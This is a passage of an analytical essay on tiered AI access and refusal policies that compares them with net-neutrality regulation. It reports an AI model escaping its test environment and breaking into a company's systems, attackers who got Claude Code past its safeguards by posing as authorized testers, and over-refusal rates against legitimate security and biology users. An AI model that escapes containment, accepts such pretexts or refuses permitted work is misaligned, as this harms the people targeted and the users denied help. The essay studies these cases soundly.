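Suppose an outside tool succeeds 10 percent of the time on the Firefox test. With Opus 5 as the fallback and Mythos 5 as the full model, *g* is (52.4 − 10) / (88.4 − 10), or 0.54. If the outside tool's success rate rises to 50 percent, *g* falls to 0.06. A better fallback is therefore more dangerous only to the extent that it outperforms the tools attackers already have.

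Anthropic uses the same principle to rate jailbreaks. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Four kinds of misuse

The table applies the formula to four cases. Both shares in the second and fourth rows come from test scores, which are only a rough stand-in for harm or value. The other shares are assumptions explained below.

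| Misuse | Reduced service | *a* | *g* | Limit on *h*/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing | Cap of 1,000 emails a day | 0.90 | 0.035 | About 2,600 |
| Vulnerability research | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | 0.93 | 0.10 | About 940 |
| Distillation | Fallback to an older model | 0.90 | 0.50 | About 18 |
| Weapons biology | Fallback to Opus 5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 101 |

A weaker model is a poor defense against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, because older models already write convincing ones. A daily cap is a better defense because the harm depends on the number of emails sent, and honest users rarely need thousands of messages a day. The example account from earlier sections could produce nearly 29,000 emails of 500 tokens daily, so a cap of 1,000 would leave about 3.5 percent of that volume. If full service is worth $100 to an innocent user and a phisher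 would do $50,000 of damage, *h*/*v* is 500 and the cap beats refusal. But if the phisher opens ten accounts, *g* rises to 0.35, the limit on *h*/*v* falls to about 260, and refusal is better.

On Fable 5, Anthropic blocks phishing that delivers malicious software, but its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no technical attack. A cap on volume would be better suited to those scams than a cybersecurity filter.

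For vulnerability research, whether reduced service is better than refusal depends on what innocent users want. Opus 4.8 reproduces known flaws about 93 percent as often as Mythos 5. Programmers who only need that kind of help lose little by falling back to Opus 4.8, while attackers lose most of their ability to build exploits. If Opus 5 were the fallback instead, *g* would be 0.59 and the limit would drop to about 160.

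The security engineer in the running example wants a working exploit, just as an attacker does. For her, *a* is also 0.10, so the fallback is no better than the better of full service and refusal. Fallback works well for people the classifier mistakes for attackers, but badly for people who have good reasons to do the same work as attackers.

Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same flaws that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. For those flaws, *g* was close to 1, so a fallback would have prevented almost nothing. Full service made more sense because defenders could also use it.

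Two facts favor refusal in distillation cases. First, the misuser is a company that may gain millions of dollars from copying a model, and an older model's answers are still useful training data. Under the table's assumptions, they keep half their value to the copier. Second, the classifiers make few mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, they flag about ten innocent users for each misuser instead of 101.

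Anthropic reported in September that its false-alarm rates were lowest for distillation, biology and frontier AI development. Refusals can also be narrow. For example, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract even the summary of Fable 5's reasoning, but most honest customers need only the answer.

Weapons biology is the clearest case for refusal, because the harm could be catastrophic and a few answers might be enough to cause it. By August, Anthropic was redirecting flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5. Anthropic reports scores of 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5 on a test of practical virology knowledge, where human experts averaged 0.22. If the test is any guide, falling back to Opus 5 removes only about 7 percent of the dangerous knowledge.

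The test may be a poor guide, though. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable in biology overall, and Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers. The company also refuses a narrow set of weapons-related questions outright, which is consistent with the calculation.

A provider can justify refusing the dangerous core of biology and still do a lot of damage by refusing everything near it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback.

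### Asking who the user is first

Fallback does little for an engineer who needs the dangerous capability itself, but checking her identity could help. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that no filter can judge an ambiguous request from its text alone, because the same words are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A user can easily invent an explanation, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking technical questions that a provider would want to answer for ordinary users.

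Wybitul proposes that a classifier sort the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and that the system then check whether the user has the credentials for that category. In the initial two-level design, ordinary content needs no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity require an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution. An outside company would do the checking.

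The system would respond in one of three ways:

1. If an unverified user's answer clearly falls into a risky category, the system stops and explains which credentials the user needs.
2. If the classifier is unsure, the user gets the answer, but the system keeps extra records and reviews them later.
3. Verified users get the answer without interruption, and the system logs it.

The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

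Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, examples from a risky subject would update only a small module, and the model would learn to activate that module when a response required that knowledge. Activating it would trigger the credential check. This design might avoid a problem with separate classifiers, which are often weaker than the models they monitor.

The title of Wybitul's paper overstates what the paper shows, since it contains no experiments. Wybitul acknowledges that the module is untested in large models and that false alarms, privacy and unequal access remain problems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's verification programs use the same basic idea and are better evidence that it is practical.

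The same formula covers verification if *a* is the share of innocent users who pass the check and *g* is the share of misusers who do. Suppose 80 percent of flagged innocent users and 5 percent of flagged misusers pass, and the provider refuses the rest. The limit is then 101 × 0.80 / 0.05, or about 1,600, compared with 505 for the original reduced service. If the paperwork is so tedious that only 20 percent of innocent users complete it, the limit falls to about 400.

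A provider with a good, accessible identity check should also be more willing to refuse unverified users, because misusers make up a larger share of that group once others have been verified. Under the first assumption, about 2,000 innocent users and 94 misusers remain unverified. Giving them the original reduced service is worthwhile only if *h*/*v* is below about 106.

### Leaving out the dangerous part

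A model can also answer part of a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier models learned to answer fully if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse otherwise. One of them, o3, gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting a firework material at a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

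The new training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns from examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the next stage, it earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A refusal with a useful suggestion might score 0.3 and 1, for a reward of 0.3, and a safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without giving an unsafe answer.

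OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, its unsafe answers were also less harmful. An automated grader rated 14.7 percent of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for o3.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides this training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in safety method, one using the new method and one trained to refuse. Human reviewers judged 90 percent of the first model's answers safe, against 87 percent of the second's. They found the first model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. The two were about equally safe on the biology prompts, but the first was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity.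 The new method's clearest benefit is a more useful answer at about the same level of safety, which in the formula means a higher *a* for a similar *g*.

Partial answers are more useful to people who want to understand something than to people who need to do it. A general account of how an exploit works may satisfy a student, but a security engineer who needs the code still doesn't get it. An attacker could also split a task into many questions and assemble the missing detail from answers that each look safe.

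Later work still uses refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model explains its refusals and offers constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. In practice, models still refuse often. In Weidener and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the harmless protein-design prompts, more than the 51.9 percent it refused in the riskier middle group. The test can't show whether these refusals came from the model's training or from a filter around it.

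## Who bears the cost of graded access?

The break-even calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can favor a policy that puts the whole loss on a small group of innocent people. In the example, 9,999 honest users lost half the value of the service, while about 990,000 others lost nothing. Whether that is fair depends largely on how the provider picked the 9,999. Providers sort people by payment, identity, employer, nationality, past behavior or the content of their requests, and most combine several of these.

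### Payment

Payment shows that a customer has money, and dangerous customers often have money. Take the same million users, 100 of whom are misusers. Suppose that 10 percent of honest users and 80 percent of misusers buy an expensive plan, the misusers because they expect to profit from it. About one in 1,250 people on the expensive plan is then a misuser, compared with one in 45,000 on the cheap plan. A provider that relaxed its safeguards for the expensive plan would be relaxing them for the riskier group.

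These shares are invented, but well-funded attackers do exist. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (Gorsky, 2026) describes a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers passed the operation off as authorized defensive testing and got Claude Code to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly 30 organizations. A state-sponsored group can afford any commercial plan.

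Charging helps by making thousands of fake accounts more expensive to run, but it also burdens honest people with little money. In *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026), a survey of 36 people, high subscription cost was the most common barrier to using AI tools for work, followed by limited regional availability. The survey is too small to compare regions, since only three respondents were both born and working in the Global South.

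A company that sells higher tiers also has a conflict of interest when it decides how much service is safe. It gains when strict limits on cheap plans push customers to upgrade, as with "damaged goods", which firms deliberately make worse to sell at a lower price, and it loses revenue when it strictly limits its largest customers. When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier, Anthropic also let subscribers use no more than 50 percent of their weekly allowance on the model, and planned to sell it through usage credits after July 7. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, guessed that the company was short of computing power, a plausible explanation that subscribers couldn't check.

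Anthropic doesn't offer its Cyber Verification Program on the free plan, and Pro subscribers can use Mythos models only by buying credits. Paying alone doesn't lift Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, but a volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software, the kind of person the program is for, has to become a paying customer to apply. Anthropic could reduce this conflict between selling access and limiting it for safety by opening verification to free users and stating which of its limits exist for safety.

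### Identity and employer

Verifying a user's name makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police someone to look for, though it doesn't reveal what the user intends. The burden falls on people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and doesn't accept photocopies.

Anthropic lets individuals apply only for its lowest tier, even if they are fully identified. The rule has some basis in risk, because an employer's device controls and background checks make stolen accounts and careless use less likely. But it also excludes competent people from the higher tiers because they work independently.

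Small firms have to prove more than established ones. A security testing firm qualifies to apply for Red Team Access with one recognized credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
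- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A skilled tester who started a one-person company last month can't meet this list, whatever the quality of her work.

An employer can also block access that the provider has granted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that give academic and nonprofit researchers access to advanced AI or computing power. Five accepted only certain types of institution, six didn't state how long access lasted, and seven didn't report whether recipients ever used what they received.

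Lavinda also describes winning a free 25-seat workspace for her research team, which she couldn't use without a review because her university required one even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking for permission, she had an automatic ticket but no substantive answer. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it illustrates why a provider that counts awards may overestimate how many people it has reached, especially at institutions without staff to review new tools.

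### Nationality

Governments sort users by nationality because some states run hacking operations and can compel their citizens to help. But a person's citizenship is very weak evidence of their intent. The US order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A state-backed group could still have tried to buy access through a reseller under someone else's name.

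Exclusion that is less explicit may last longer. Gorsky points out that the known members of Anthropic's restricted Mythos program were mostly large US companies, later joined by NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. No African government, network operator or university was among them. Africa also has fewer people to do the security work manually. In 2023, Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals, compared with 482,985 in the United States.

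Gorsky wrote in June, before Anthropic opened Mythos more broadly to verified applicants in October. An African bank may now have a new route to access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it approves in each country, so it is hard to tell whether the route works.

### Past behavior

An account's past behavior is better evidence of risk than its owner's wealth or nationality. Basing access on that behavior also gives people some control over how the provider treats them. The main burdens fall on newcomers, who have no record, and on people the provider bans by mistake.

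Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Many were probably fake accounts whose owners had no grounds for appeal. In the earlier period, there were 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, a success rate of about 3.3 percent, according to company figures reproduced by the campaign No AI Lockout.

A low success rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were superficial. Social media offers a rough comparison. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the European Union. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it overturned 52 percent of content removals when it could examine the content. At that rate, outside reviewers of Anthropic's 52,000 appeals would restore about 27,000 accounts instead of 1,700. The true number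 could be far lower, because judging a post is different from judging a pattern of account activity, and people choose which disputes to bring.

Bans can also punish people for what a colleague did. In the online post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a firm says it lost its whole Claude team account without explanation and got no reply to its questions. Its staff wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had caused the ban. Nobody has confirmed the story, but a firm that doesn't know why it was banned can't correct its behavior or show that the provider made a mistake.

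### The content of the request

Sorting requests by content targets the harm most directly, because a dangerous answer is dangerous whoever pays for it. But it burdens people whose honest work resembles an attack. Anthropic openly accepted this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked: "We knew this would be frustrating for legitimate biology users".

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured the burden on security workers. They collected 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three AI models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. The wording made a big difference:

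| Feature of the request | Refused without it | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| A statement that the user is authorized | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| The same statement, in requests that also contain such words | 28.7% | 50.0% |

Students who explained that they were allowed to do the work got more refusals. Harder tasks might have prompted more explanations, so the team resent the same tasks without them. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. The models refused most often when students asked for help fixing weaknesses in their systems (43.8 percent) and analyzing malicious software (34.3 percent), and never refused to analyze logs.

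All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current services. The underlying problem remains, because an attacker can easily claim to be authorized, as the spies who misled Claude Code did. Since a model has good reason not to rely on such claims, an honest engineer needs a way to prove her role outside the conversation.

### What security workers say

Most of the recent evidence from defenders is testimony. In *The safety penalty*, an essay for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2,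 an open-weight model. Bianco notes that most organizations couldn't have switched so easily.

He also overstates the case when he writes that attackers avoid this penalty entirely. An attacker who uses an open model usually gives up some capability, and one who tries to get past a closed model's safeguards may spend days on it. But an attacker can do that work before the attack begins, while a defender may discover that a model refuses a request only during a break-in, when a delay of even an hour matters.

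In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 19, 2026), a developer who blogs as techtipsy gives a more personal account. Claude Code found a small security flaw in the developer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it before it fixed the flaw. The developer looked up the verification program and objected to waiting several business days, showing an ID or passport, and giving up any exemption from data retention. An open-weight model on European servers confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

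Anthropic's rules are somewhat milder than this suggests. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, and organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. Even so, the requirements seem to have discouraged someone described in the post from applying. Such people wouldn't appear in a count of rejected applications, even if Anthropic published one.

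Other experiences have been better. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Growing demand has since slowed some reviews.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter opposing the US government's June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The letter shows broad concern about losing access, but it opposed a government ban, not the companies' ordinary safeguards.

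These accounts come from people with strong feelings or something to sell, and people who weren't blocked rarely write about it. Better evidence would come from asking a random sample of security workers how often a model stopped them, how long the delay lasted, and whether they applied for verification or gave up, but nobody seems to have done such a survey.

### Favoring defenders on purpose

Some advocates of unequal access reply that the inequality should be deliberate. Differential access is a strategy of giving defenders better AI than attackers can get. It offers developers three approaches, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are:

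| Approach | Risk of the ability | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium | Vetted defenders, in tiers |
| Deny by default | Highest | A few carefully chosen defenders |

The developer ranks defenders by how much damage their failure would cause and how safely they could use the model. Large cloud companies and makers of operating systems come first. Power and water companies also get priority, but need help with security and training. Skilled independent researchers come next, because they can fix flaws that affect many others. An ordinary small business gets only the basic service.

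The strategy could still help that small business. If Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows, every company that installs the update is safer, including those that could never have used the model themselves. A security firm with 300 small clients can protect all of them after passing one check. Anthropic now accepts applications for this kind of service, in which the firm's staff operate Claude and clients receive only the finished work.

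But indirect protection can fail the organizations that need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support the approach but criticize how companies have applied it. They point out that hospitals and utilities run all day and can't easily stop to install every update. If AI uncovers flaws faster than these organizations can fix them, attackers get more opportunities. A hospital without access to the model could then be worse off because others have it.

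Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A utility that can pay for 100 scans a year with a small model could afford four with Mythos. They want the US government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the best ones, and to develop automated testing that it could eventually offer to local governments and infrastructure operators. Such help would do more for small organizations than permission to use a model they can't afford or operate. Their memo is a proposal and doesn't measure how many attacks such a program would prevent.

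### A proposal for three public tiers

Companies currently decide most of these questions themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would have regulators or other independent bodies decide instead. Its first tier, for learning, would offer modest models that anyone could download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, would increase identity checks and monitoring with capability. The third would contain the most capable systems, which only vetted organizations could use, with complete records.

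An evaluator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

A tutoring program rated 1, 3, 1 and 1 would therefore go into the third tier because of its autonomy. This rule prevents a developer from hiding a dangerous feature behind a harmless purpose, but it also biases errors toward higher tiers. If each rating has an independent 10 percent chance of being too high, a system that belongs in the first tier has a 34 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of being placed in a higher one.

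Toh and Jain also propose a curve in which permitted access falls as capability, autonomy and potential harm rise. They don't give values for the curve, and they say their graphs are illustrative. So the paper doesn't show where to draw the boundaries or how much harm the tiers would prevent. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is young, that the system needs institutions to run it, and that restricting the best models concentrates power.

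The proposal also leaves the fairness question mostly open, because it sorts AI systems in much more detail than it sorts people. It would grant access to the third tier based partly on "legitimate need" and "organizational responsibility". A regulator would still have to decide whether a freelance security tester or a bank in Nairobi meets those standards.

### Does the limit protect the company that sets it?

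The objection about self-interest is strongest for limits on AI development, because the people Anthropic restricts include its competitors. Making the limit on Fable 5 visible answered the complaint about secrecy but not the one about self-interest. Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, told followers that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Researchers who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease might need help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic also had an obvious financial interest in staying ahead, because it had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch.

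The defense of graded access is that helping everyone equally would speed up the least careful developers. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes similar reasoning from Anthropic, which said that having the option to pause AI development would be good, but that it would not pause alone because the "least cautious" developers could catch up. If that reasoning is right, withholding help from reckless rivals gives careful developers more time for safety work.

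The limit depends on the subject of the request, however, not on how careful the developer is, so it affects a cautious university group and a reckless company alike. The reckless company can also use another model. If it would finish a project in 12 months with Fable 5 and in 12 and a half with the best alternative, the limit delays the project by two weeks.

Anthropic could make its safety argument more convincing by exempting developers who meet a published safety standard, as judged by an outside body. Competitors who met the standard would then get full service, and Anthropic would give up some of its commercial advantage. As long as Anthropic makes the rule, applies it to others and keeps using its own best model for the same work, outsiders can't easily tell whether its safety or commercial motives matter more.

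### When is unequal service justified?

Someone who gets worse service can reasonably ask for a justification that would persuade even her. "Most users benefit" isn't enough, because that reasoning could justify almost any burden on a minority.

The rule should first be connected to risk, meaning that honest people pass it much more often than misusers do. The provider should check this with data. Rules based on content or past behavior can meet this standard, and so can rules based on identity when it makes bans effective, but rules based on payment mostly can't. If a cheaper or less intrusive check works as well, the provider should use it. For example, a one-person firm could show a record of responsibly reported flaws instead of a second employee's certificate.

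People also need to know that a limit applies to them and roughly why. Anthropic criticized the US government's June order because the letter gave no specific details about the security concern. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same standard would suit a company that bans a customer. The company can withhold details that would help an attacker and still say whether the problem was a request, a payment or a colleague's account.

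An appeal should then go to someone who didn't make the original decision and has no stake in the revenue. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its security program reapply after seven days, which helps if they have better evidence but not if the company misjudged the evidence they already gave. Outside review seems to attract people who need it. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Outside review would be too slow during a cyberattack, so hospitals and other likely victims need approval in advance.

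Finally, there should be a realistic way to earn fuller access. A newcomer could start with supervised use and gain permissions as her record grows, and a school that can't run its own security program could get help from an approved service. A ban based on nationality offers no such way, because nothing a person does at work will change her citizenship.

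## How have regulators overseen tiered networks, and could they oversee tiered AI?

Each AI company decides for itself what notice, justification and appeal to offer the people whose service it reduces. Telecommunications regulators have spent almost two decades trying to make similar standards binding on internet providers. Some of their rules changed what providers did, and others failed for reasons unrelated to whether throttling was harmful.

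### Why the US ban on throttling kept collapsing

In 2008 the FCC, the US communications regulator, acted against Comcast for interfering with BitTorrent, although no law clearly gave it the power to do so. The Communications Act of 1934 covers telephones, broadcasting and, since 1984, cable television, but the FCC had decided in 2002 that cable internet was none of these. It therefore relied on a general clause that lets it do whatever its other duties require.

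In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Tatel, 2010), a federal appeals court rejected this argument. The FCC had to tie its order to a specific duty that Congress had given it, and the policy statements it mainly cited did not create one. The court threw out the order without deciding whether Comcast had behaved reasonably.

After that, the FCC's power depended on a label. US law treats the provider of a "telecommunications service" as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on reasonable terms, as a telephone company does. It regulates an "information service" only lightly. In 2014, the same court ruled that the FCC could not impose carrier-like duties on internet providers while it labeled them information services, so the agency changed the label. Later commissions changed it back and forth, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference*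 (2025) describes:

| Date | Decision | Could providers slow selected traffic afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The FCC adopts its first general rules | Only within limits |
| January 2014 | A court strikes down the conduct rules but keeps the disclosure rule | Yes |
| 2015 | The FCC changes the label and bans throttling | No |
| 2017 | The FCC votes to change the label back and repeal the ban | Yes, from June 2018 |
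| April 2024 | The FCC restores the 2015 label and rules | Yes, because a court put the new rules on hold |
| January 2025 | The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, strikes down the 2024 rules | Yes |

For years, courts accepted these reversals because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, so the Sixth Circuit decided the question for itself. It reasoned that internet providers fit the legal definition of an information service because they offer customers the "capability" to obtain and use information. The 2024 rules never took effect. The FCC removed them from its regulations in July 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Wireline Bureau Reverts to Pre-Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

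The explicit federal ban on throttling was in force for only about three years. The courts that ruled against the FCC in 2010, 2014 and 2025 did so because they found that the agency lacked the power to forbid throttling, not because they found throttling harmless. A legislature that wants a regulator to oversee AI tiers should grant that power explicitly, because an agency that relies on a broad reading of an older law may lose in court even if it shows that a practice is harmful.

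### California keeps the rules, for now

California responded to the federal repeal by passing SB 822 in 2018. *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, says the law essentially wrote the FCC's 2015 rules into state law. Internet providers sued, arguing that federal deregulation overrode it. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), reasoning that once the FCC had given up its authority over internet service, it could not stop states from regulating it.

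In 2026, the federal government instead offered California about $1.4 billion to extend internet access if the state gave up net neutrality and other internet rules, Johnson (2026) reported in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*. According to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, accepting the grant by the November 1 deadline would make state internet regulations unenforceable for 14 years. Trendacosta and Liu (2026) objected in *California*, an appeal for the digital rights group EFF, that the state would also lose affordability laws and public safety protections.

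California has told the federal agency that runs the program that it will take the $1.8 billion but doesn't believe it has to stop enforcing its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. If federal officials disagree, the two sides may end up in court again. State AI laws could face similar pressure, because the federal government can attach conditions to money even when it can't override a state law directly.

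### When is unequal treatment reasonable?

Every version of the US rules allowed some unequal treatment, so most disputes were about what counted as reasonable network management. The FCC's 2008 order against Comcast, *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation*, required a company that singled out particular applications to have a critically important goal and "a tight fit" between that goal and its methods.

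The FCC assumed that easing congestion was important enough to justify slowing some users, but found that Comcast often slowed people who weren't causing it and spared people who were. Some of Comcast's equipment also covered a wide area, so it could interrupt connections in neighborhoods without congestion.

Comcast also had less discriminatory options. It could have charged extra for very heavy use, slowed the heaviest users whatever they were doing, or worked with software makers to reduce the load.

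The FCC also rejected Comcast's defense that it only delayed traffic, because an interrupted transfer never resumed unless one of the computers started a new connection. By Comcast's logic, a telephone company that cut off every call would only be delaying conversations, because people could redial. The FCC added that the choice of word didn't matter, since customers had lost access to content and programs either way. Similarly, if an AI company describes a fallback as "reduced service" but the weaker model can't do the job, the company has in effect refused the user and needs a justification strong enough for a refusal.

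Seven years later, the FCC's *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015) replaced this case-by-case approach with three bans. Internet providers could not block lawful content, slow it because of what it was or who sent it, or take payment to favor some traffic. The first two bans had an exception for practices "primarily used for and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose", but not for practices adopted for business reasons. The ban on paid priority had no exception because the FCC considered paid priority inherently a business practice.

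In 2014, Verizon planned to slow heavy users on old "unlimited" plans, and briefly called this reasonable network management before dropping the idea. The FCC cited this as an example of a bad excuse, and worried that such slowdowns pushed people into plans with smaller data allowances. If a slowdown ends when a customer changes plans but the network is just as busy, congestion is probably not the main reason for it.

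### One rule across Europe

While the US changed its rules repeatedly, the European Union has kept the same basic law since 2015. Its central provision, *Article 3 Safeguarding of open internet access*, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, whatever its sender, content or application, but permits reasonable traffic management.

The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) explains that reasonable traffic management must be transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate, must not rest on commercial considerations, and must not last longer than necessary. A provider may treat categories of traffic differently if their technical needs really differ. For example, it can send a voice call ahead of a large download because delay harms the call more.

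A provider may go further and block or slow particular services only to comply with the law, protect the security of the network, or deal with temporary or exceptional congestion. If the network is regularly congested, the provider should expand it instead. Under this rule, an AI company could slow some customers during a sudden surge in demand, but could not use a permanent shortage of chips to justify slowing them.

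The hardest European cases concerned zero-rating, which means not counting certain apps against a customer's data allowance. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice found that Telenor's plans in Hungary broke the rule of equal treatment, because the company blocked or slowed everything except favored apps once customers had used up their data.

The court went further in 2021, in cases about Vodafone and Telekom Deutschland. It held that exempting selected apps from data allowances was unequal treatment for commercial reasons. Telekom's customers had accepted slower video in return for the exemption, as T-Mobile's Binge On customers had in the US, and the court rejected the speed limit on video along with the rest of the arrangement. BEREC, the European regulators' joint body, revised its guidelines the following year. National regulators must take close account of these guidelines when they enforce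 the law.

The Digital Networks Act, which the European Commission proposed in January 2026, would move these rules into a broader telecommunications law but keep their main principles.

### Comparing rules by their results

Regulators have used three main tools against throttling: rules about conduct, duties to disclose, and independent measurement. Three cases give a rough idea of how long a remedy took:

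| Practice | Main tool | From start to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast's interference with BitTorrent | Measurement, then an FCC order | 2007–2008 | Comcast replaced the system |
| AT&T's slowing of "unlimited" plans | Law against deceptive claims | 2011–2019 | Refunds and clearer advertising |
| Telekom's zero-rated plans in Germany | Rule of equal treatment | 2017–2023 | The regulator ended the plans |

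Comcast changed fastest, though the FCC didn't force it to. In a statement on the order, Comcast pointed out that it had not been fined and that it had announced the deadline itself four months earlier. By the time of that announcement, the FCC was already investigating and customers had published their test results. Public evidence and the threat of regulation seem to have been the main reasons Comcast changed.

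Bans on throttling have had mixed results. The app Wehe detected Sprint slowing Skype in January 2018, when the US ban was still in force, although the FCC had already voted to repeal it. Wehe also found throttling in Germany and the United Kingdom while the EU rule applied to both, but none at French mobile operators. A ban probably works best when companies expect someone to detect violations and act on them.

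AT&T's case shows how regulators can use disclosure law against throttling without banning it. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company for slowing data for customers on "unlimited" plans after they had used as little as two gigabytes in a month. According to KTVU's *AT&T to pay $60M in settlement over allegations it misled customers*, the practice affected more than 3.5 million customers, and some lost nearly 90 percent of their speed.

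AT&T argued that its status as a common carrier exempted it from FTC regulation. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that the agency could regulate the parts of a carrier's business that weren't common carriage. AT&T settled the next year for $60 million in partial refunds. It also had to state any important limit on speed or volume clearly and right beside the claim it qualified, rather than only through a link or pop-up window.

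The settlement came eight years after the slowing began and averaged about $17 for each of 3.5 million customers. It gave them some compensation for a broken promise, but AT&T could keep slowing their service as long as it told them. Disclosure helps most when customers can switch to a company with better terms, and much less when they have only one provider or need an AI model that only one company has.

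Disclosure also has to be specific. Comcast argued in 2008 that it had always told customers about its practices, because its terms mentioned limits on upload and download rates. The FCC replied that nobody could have guessed from those terms that the company was interrupting BitTorrent. People who don't know about a limit are likely to blame the wrong company. Some Comcast customers would have assumed the file-sharing program was broken, which harms its maker.

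Measurement can show that a practice exists, but regulators also need to know who is responsible. By early 2024, people had run more than two million Wehe tests. Shmeis notes that the original app could detect slowing somewhere between a phone and the test server, but couldn't prove that the customer's own internet provider was the cause. Her team built an extension called WeHeY that does this in three steps:

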